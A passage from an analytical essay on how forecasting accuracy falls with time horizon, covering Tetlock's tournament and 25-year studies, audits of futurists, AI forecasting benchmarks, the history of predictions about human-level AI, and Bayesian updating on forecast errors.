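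Mellers and colleagues measured how accuracy changed as the outcome came closer. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The original scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to match the scale used above. A forecaster who gave every outcome an equal chance would have scored about 0.27 over that year's questions.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
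|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained forecasters in teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

When a question opened, untrained volunteers were only a little better than chance, and superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained volunteers were in its final week. Confident forecasts were also less reliable early on. Events that people called certain in the first fifth of a question's life happened about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those called certain in the last fifth.

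The project's superforecasters were the top 2% of first-year forecasters, sixty people whom the researchers put into five teams for the second year. If their lead had been due to luck, it should have shrunk, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's later book, reports some turnover, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, also describes forecasting skill as surprisingly consistent over time. So a good record on a year of short-range questions is evidence of how well someone will do on similar questions the next year.

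The kind of skill the record measures is less clear. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, so part of their lead came from checking the news and updating their forecasts. They also worked in teams of only top performers.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to conditions and concluded that 45 minutes of training in probability and working in a team both improved accuracy. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that tries to separate ability from strategy. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so they could score well by picking easy questions and waiting until the answer was nearly known. Once the model accounted for these choices, the benefits of training and teams shrank,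 disappeared or in some cases reversed. Strategic habits also helped distinguish superforecasters from everyone else, so it is difficult to say what explains their accuracy.

The original analysis partly guarded against this by comparing people's scores question by question, and the effects remained when the researchers allowed for how early and how often people forecast. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers rejects the reanalysis, arguing that choosing questions and timing answers are skills that accurate forecasters need. She has proposed a joint experiment with the critics in which everyone would answer the same questions in the same period.

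Mellers has a good case when the task is hiring a forecaster to follow the news, since knowing when to revisit a forecast is part of the job. The case is weaker for judging a claim about 2100, because that forecast is needed long before the outcome is known. The first column of the table is a better guide to that kind of forecast than the last column.

Even the best forecasters fail to predict some events only a few months away. In September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their figure as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 scored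 by untrained individuals.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

The main evidence on much longer-range political forecasts comes from a side project of Tetlock's, which collected forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, of whom 11 counted as specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes and secession. The others were well-educated generalists. All the questions had been settled by 2022.

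In each year the forecasters considered whether 21 countries, ranging from Pakistan to Sweden, would become declared nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one, so the event happened for five of the 42 questions (12%). The 40 questions about border changes were asked only in 1997, and nine of the changes (23%) happened. For example, Sudan split, and Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine moved.

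Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines. One always said that nothing would change. The other gave every question the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average Brier scores:

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | "Nothing changes" | True base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
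| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse with distance in every column, but some of the decline is unrelated to skill. Only 2% of the nuclear events had happened within five years, so almost any cautious forecast scored well. Tetlock and colleagues avoid this problem by also using the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen country that changed had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

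Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries on the study, that proliferation specialists' accuracy fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and being a specialist did not help.

The specialists were more accurate because they could better identify which countries would build nuclear weapons. At 25 years, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average probabilities of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that never built a bomb, such as Taiwan (1%, against the generalists' 7%) and Saudi Arabia (6%, against 14%). One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later. The specialists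 did worse on Iran, giving it 52% against the generalists' 46%.

Etel Solingen, a political scientist and one of the commentators, suggests that the generalists reasoned from the simple theory that countries in dangerous neighbourhoods want nuclear weapons and will build them if they can. Tetlock and colleagues note that this theory points towards something like Kennedy's 1963 projection of 25 or more nuclear powers. The specialists also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military attack.

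Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, offers a more general explanation based on what he calls causal regularity. If the same causes reliably produce the same result, even outsiders can forecast it, and if every case is different, nobody can, so expertise should help most in between. Nuclear proliferation falls in between because building a bomb takes a known set of materials, skills and motives, whereas borders change for many reasons peculiar to each place. Treisman also argues that forecasting does not always get harder with distance. He says the effect of economic development on democracy, for example, is easier to predict over the long run than the short run. Causal regularity would explain the results well, but Treisman proposed it after seeing them, so they cannot count as a test of it.

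### How much the 25-year study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses. The samples were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. The researchers also picked slow-moving subjects to give people a fair chance, which they describe as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

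The specialists' lead over generalists also calls for caution because it rests on few independent outcomes. It was statistically significant across 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but only three countries went nuclear. The answers for one country at 10 and 25 years are closely related, and so are the answers from 1988 and 1997. The lead did grow slightly when the researchers scored Iran as if it had become a nuclear power, and it shrank but remained when they imagined an arms race across the Middle East.

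A nuclear war would have had a much larger effect. In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one did, so the specialists have the better combined Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 on the Brier score and 3.21 against 2.63 on the log score. A war between 2007 and 2022 would also have put them behind, but by less. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that a single nuclear war at the wrong moment would have ruined the best forecasters' reputations.

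The outcome is very weak evidence of who was right. The specialists gave 25 years without nuclear use a probability of 89% and the others gave it 82%, so the outcome favours the specialists by a factor of only about 1.1. Their better record doesn't help with the longer forecasts either, because the two groups nearly agreed. The specialists put the probability of nuclear use at 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100 years, and the others put it at 30% and 42%.

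To see how accuracy might decline beyond 25 years, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores and extended it:

Brier score after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

α is the time at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls how steeply it rises. On this projection, just after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50%. The proliferation specialists would still beat that rule comfortably at 100 years.

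These projections deserve little weight. They extend to 100 years but rest on three horizons, the longest of which is 25 years. The curve also rises towards 1, the score of someone who is certain and always wrong, although a forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. Even that is a weak baseline for rare events, because predicting no change scores better at every horizon in the table.

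Many forecasters did not adjust their probabilities correctly for longer periods. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in each five-year period should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. People whose five-year figure was 10% or more usually raised it by less than this rule requires, and the proliferation specialists came closest to following it. The average of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

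### Why audits of futurists disagree

People have also graded forecasts by futurists, which look further ahead and cover far more subjects than the forecasts about nuclear tests and borders. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to find and score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky read the results as mixed, with Asimov doing well and Heinlein badly, and concluded that the futurists' track record seemed "fine". He was responding to the argument that past failures prove long-range forecasting is hopeless.

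Later the same year, Luu published a much harsher audit of a different group of futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the designer Buckminster Fuller and the physicist Michio Kaku. Luu found most of their predictions wrong and thought that the worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea. The few who did well relied on detailed knowledge of a subject or on base rates. One was Bryan Caplan, Tetlock's critic, who made public bets and won them. This pattern fits Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs, although Luu alone chose and graded the forecasters.

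The two audits disagree partly because they graded different people and addressed different questions. A writer who is right about half the time has shown that predicting decades ahead is possible, but has not given readers much reason to trust the next prediction. Neither audit had a baseline, so neither can show whether half is a good score. The 25-year study had far fewer forecasts, but it had baselines and stated probabilities, so it is better evidence of how accuracy declines with distance.

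### AI systems and superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the best human forecasters. Its dataset questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its market questions come from prediction platforms. When the test began in 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best AI model. They still led in October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

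By July 2026 several AI systems had likely caught up with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first and reports that it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events and so depend more on judgment than on looking up data.

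The superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and the AI systems have since answered different ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty to compare them. An analysis called *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters' overall score gives 57 settled market questions as much weight as 521 dataset questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to the claim of parity, saying that AI models had not matched its forecasters in a small sample of its own client work. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

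*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus tournament in which ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

On ordinary short-range questions, AI systems are about as good as the best people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says researchers now need to learn how this accuracy falls on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if a particular party won an election.

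ForecastBench and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have so far scored only short-range forecasts. A system joins ForecastBench's preliminary ranking about ten days after it enters and the main ranking after 50 days. The superforecasters answered in mid-2024, so their forecasts that had settled by July 2026 looked at most about two years ahead. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast risks as far as 2100, but so far only questions that settled within about three years have been scored.

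## The record of predictions about human-level AI

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, so it is one of the few hard questions with a long record of predictions. The term broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ, and the choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. Sceptics often say that human-level AI has always been twenty years away, and that we should therefore discount anyone who says it is close.

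### The early promises

The best-known predictions came from leaders of the field. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in the same year that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

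All these dates have passed. People remember the promises for the same reason they remember Kennedy's forecast about nuclear powers, so the promises are a poor guide to what most researchers thought. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 63 people in the field when human-level AI would arrive. Their median answer was fifty years, according to *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI. The group adds that Michie apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the figure is rough. Still, his respondents seem to have been much more cautious than Simon.

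### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to go beyond the famous examples in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these 95 into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the named year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance. Phrases such as "during this century" required a judgment call.

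The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, but about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts, and the range accounted for 21 of the former (34%) and 13 of the latter (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

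Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because people who forecast human-level AI get almost no feedback. Someone who predicts it will arrive in twenty years learns little about their accuracy until then.

Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's intuition rather than a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala apparently read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, five people, including Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. In the new sorting, the share of predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for people working directly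 on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

The groups differ, but nobody can tell from these figures which is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. People who think general AI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* analyses the 65 predictions left after AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not about general AI. It gives some support to the sceptics' saying, since forecasters before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, typically around thirty years. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a prediction in public named dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys,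 as one would expect if people with exciting dates are more likely to announce them.

### How researchers' dates moved

Surveys partly avoid this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

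A larger series of surveys uses a harder test, whether unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

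Forecasts put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. The forecast date got earlier, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if human-level AI had always been forecast to be the same distance away.

Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Their dates for the 32 specific achievements covered by both surveys, such as writing a hit song or folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 13-year shift may therefore reflect a general change of mood as well as new evidence.

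Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to name the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, and the answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, such as 20 years, which put the 50% date 34 years away. The 50% date was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. The same group's forecast could therefore look much too early or much too late, depending on the wording.

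### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when human-level AI would arrive instead of asking people. Her "biological anchors" report starts from the amount of computation needed to train an AI system. GPT-3, the largest system of the time, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra estimated how many a human-level system would need by comparing it with things in nature, such as the human brain or the brains of all the animals that have ever lived, and gave each of these "anchors" a weight.

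She then projected how fast the supply of computation would grow as companies spent more money, chips got cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each operation. Her median forecast for when the supply would meet the need was 2053.

The blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithms. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it actually improved by about 200%. Mostly for that reason, the effective supply of computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, where she had expected 3.6-fold. Small differences in a growth rate add up quickly. The time needed to cross a gap of twelve powers of ten, roughly the size of gap in her report, is

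years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

which gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Tom Davidson had published an updated version of the model in 2023 with a median of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into it, the answer was 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She lowered the figure because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve efficiency on a task that no system could yet do. Later research suggested that efficiency improves faster on new tasks, because researchers have already found most of the easy improvements on old ones. She had acknowledged that this was the part of the model she had studied least.

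Alexander's account gives some reason to doubt that Cotra would have adjusted some other number to keep a respectable-sounding date. The study she used was the most relevant one available, and even its unadjusted figure would have been far too low.

Other critics had raised better objections at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would invent a faster one first. Alexander thinks no such invention has arrived, but existing methods have advanced so fast that Yudkowsky's doubts about the 2050s now look sound. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, said the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities. The model gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive as early as many people now expect.

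Alexander says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, not with an outcome. Cotra's growth rates have been tested, and one was badly wrong. Her predicted date and her estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs have not yet been tested.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most of the forecasters had come through the site's newsletter and social media. The first five rows of the table list tests of AI systems.

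| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
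| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' predictions were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too low for hacking and too high for software. The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24% before some of them answered.

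Forecasters made their largest errors on questions outside the tests. They predicted about half the revenue that the three companies achieved and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI found that many had assumed revenue would double or triple, as in earlier years, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey's starting revenue figure was also a few months out of date.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the score from always saying 50%, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

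People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate over a year of predictions as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be luck, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's date. Optimists about AI also do not always overestimate it, as this unusually optimistic group underestimated revenue by half.

### What 2026 settled in mathematics

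Forecasts about mathematics provide a much longer test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, and several groups had forecast when AI would solve another.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects regular forecasts from a panel of AI experts and 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first results. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the panel's forecasts for 2030 and those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel. Metaculus asked a stricter question in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

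| Forecasters | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Even odds by about 2050 |
| Panel experts, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Panel superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 21% by 2030 |
| Dan Mayland | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
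| 17 Metaculus users | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Even odds by December 2035 |

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), includes a proof that a computer can check. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had set its model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems only a week earlier, and that its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't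 expect it to solve any". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day.

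In 2023 the AI researchers had expected this to take 27 years, but it took about three. The panel's error was smaller, since it had given a 20% chance, and events with that chance should happen one time in five. Mayland did better because he took seriously a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying so, but the first solution came about twenty months after his remark, though from a rival company.

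The panel's question is still not formally settled. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a journal or similar outlet has published it and two more years have passed, so it cannot accept either proof before late 2028. The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Mayland said 2% because he had read the rules, and he will get an excellent score, while someone who said 60% because they correctly foresaw the mathematics will get a bad one.

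The Metaculus question may lead to a different dispute, because it requires an AI "operating independently". Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had worked for nearly a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes, partly with OpenAI's software. OpenAI says its researchers and AI agents did not see that work before it was made public, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

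In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of something nobody could put a date on. They distinguished "grind", where more work and money bring steady progress, from "insight", which depends on a new idea, and thought that people forecast grind fairly well and insight badly. AI has made the boundary less clear. The Navier–Stokes problem had gone decades without the insight needed to solve it, but OpenAI resolved it within days by a method that looked a lot like grind, running as many as 10,000 AI agents at once and using millions of dollars' worth of computing.

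### The newest expert forecasts

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

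These dates assume that agreement comes this century, so they make AI look closer than the panel thinks it is. With a 20% chance of no agreement this century, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, later than the median in Cotra's report. Alexander's impression that informed people's estimates now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s therefore leaves out a good part of this panel.

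Experts and superforecasters on the panel both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. Their forecasts of one short-term measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, already looked cautious before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the best AI system could complete tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a new model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

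### "Always twenty years away"

The saying is partly true of public predictions, which have clustered a few decades ahead since long before 2000. It is not true of the large researcher surveys, where the forecast date has come much closer. The 2023 survey and the 2026 panel both gave dates 24 years ahead, which a sceptic could cite in reply, but different groups were answering different questions, and the panel's date was conditional.

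The argument also needs a base rate, which it takes from past predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed. That rate is zero, and it had to be, because until human-level AI exists, a prediction of its date can only be proved wrong. Suppose it arrives in 2040 and a hundred excellent forecasters had picked dates spread evenly between 2020 and 2060. By the end of 2026, about seventeen would have been proved wrong, all for picking dates that were too early, and none would have been proved right.

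Forecasts that human-level AI is far away have a flattering record because it hasn't arrived yet. Someone who had said every year since 1950 that it was more than twenty years away would have been right every time up to 2006, the last year whose forecast has come due. If it arrives in 2040, every such forecast made from 2020 onwards will be wrong. Forecasts of rare disasters such as nuclear war have the same weakness. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of pandemics, where people who put the yearly chance near zero usually have a better record than people who correctly say 2%, until a pandemic comes.

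Those 57 correct forecasts are also worth much less than they seem, because their twenty-year periods overlap. Only three separate periods of twenty years have ended since 1950. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn a short run of results into a probability. With no arrivals in three periods, it gives

(0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20%

for the next twenty years. The rule is crude, and the answer would be different for someone who started counting in another year. But even this base rate, which ignores everything researchers have learned about AI, does not make human-level AI a remote possibility.

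The early failures show that eminent researchers could be very confident and very wrong when they relied on intuition. That is a good reason to give little weight today to a date that an eminent person gives without supporting arguments. If people would say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, their prediction is not evidence that AI is either near or far away, and we should believe whatever we would have believed without it.

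The failures count less against forecasts that use another method. Unlike Simon, Cotra had measurements of how fast the relevant inputs were growing, so anyone could later check her figures and correct the wrong one. But nobody has measured how much computation human-level AI needs, which is a weakness her method shares with his. Armstrong and Sotala had already warned that forecasts based on computing power work only if the forecasters can show that AI needs no new insights.

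A field's predictions can be too early in one period and too late in another because the speed of progress changes. The founders of AI saw quick successes on puzzles and expected them to continue, but computers were weak, and tasks that people find easy, such as seeing and moving around, proved very hard for machines. Around 2010, as Alexander notes, the amount of computation in the largest AI training runs began to grow much faster. Forecasters who assumed that progress would continue at older rates then underestimated it. Cotra made this mistake with algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's forecasters made it with revenue. Forecasters at any one time see the same recent trend, so they tend to make the same mistake.

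It is risky to correct current forecasts for the bias in earlier ones. In 2023, someone who knew only the early record, in which experts had always been too optimistic, might have added ten years to the researchers' forecast of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. That would have moved the date from 2050 to 2060, further from the correct answer of 2026.

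## How far a wrong forecast should move you

We can use probability theory to calculate how much past forecasting errors matter. For each forecast, the calculation uses the probability of what happened under one view and under a rival view. Adding ten years to every new forecast because the old ones predicted dates that were too early is only a guess at how much those errors matter.

### The odds rule

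Suppose two analysts, A and B, disagree about whether a certain country will test a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. A gives it 90% and B gives it 40%, and no test takes place. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each analyst's view after the outcome:

P(A after) = P(A before) × P(outcome if A is right) ÷ P(outcome)

P(B after) = P(B before) × P(outcome if B is right) ÷ P(outcome)

The last term is the same in both lines, so dividing the line for B by the line for A removes it:

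odds on B after = odds on B before × P(outcome if B is right) ÷ P(outcome if A is right)

The ratio of the last two terms is the likelihood ratio. B gave a 60% chance that there would be no test and A gave 10%, so the odds shift towards B by a factor of 6. A reader who thought A and B equally credible should now give B's view a probability of 86%. A reader who started at 9 to 1 in favour of A should still prefer A, but only by 1.5 to 1. Both readers have updated correctly on the same evidence, although they still disagree.

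If the country had tested a weapon, the odds would have moved towards A by a factor of only 2.25 (90 ÷ 40). A miss lowers the odds on a confident forecaster by more than a hit raises them.

To combine several forecasts, the reader multiplies their likelihood ratios together. Log scores make this easier because logarithms turn multiplying into adding. A's log score for the missing test is −ln(0.1) = 2.30 and B's is −ln(0.6) = 0.51, so the gap is 1.79, which is ln(6). Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, state the general result that the gap between two log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The gap of 1.25 between Ana's and Ben's total log scores is therefore the logarithm of 3.5, the factor by which their ten results favoured Ben. Once an auditor has added up the log scores, readers only have to supply their own starting odds.

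Brier scores cannot be converted into odds in this way. A's score for the missing test is 0.81 and B's is 0.16, but the gap of 0.65 does not correspond to any particular odds. Dawid and Musio show that, under reasonable conditions, proper scores such as the Brier score also eventually identify the true view, so the Brier score is still a sound way to rank forecasters with long records.

Codebreakers used the odds rule in the Second World War. I. J. Good, the statistician who later forecast an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good recalls that Turing measured evidence in "bans", each a factor of ten. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, is a factor of about 1.26, which Good thought was about the smallest change in the strength of evidence that people can sense. A factor of 2 is 3 decibans,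 a factor of 20 is 13, and A's miss is nearly 8. Good's *Weight of Evidence* sums up the method as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

The rule compares only the views that somebody has put forward. B did better than A, but a third analyst who gave the test a 5% chance did better than B by 95 to 60. As forecasts accumulate, the odds come to favour the view closest to the truth, even if all the views are wrong. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* warns that with AI the right view may be missing, and notes that people who had thought about the subject for years failed to foresee the rise of large language models. If every view gave the outcome a tiny probability, a reader should suspect that nobody has thought of the right view yet.

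### What the error counts against

The 6 to 1 applies to the two forecasts. It does not automatically apply to everything else A believes.

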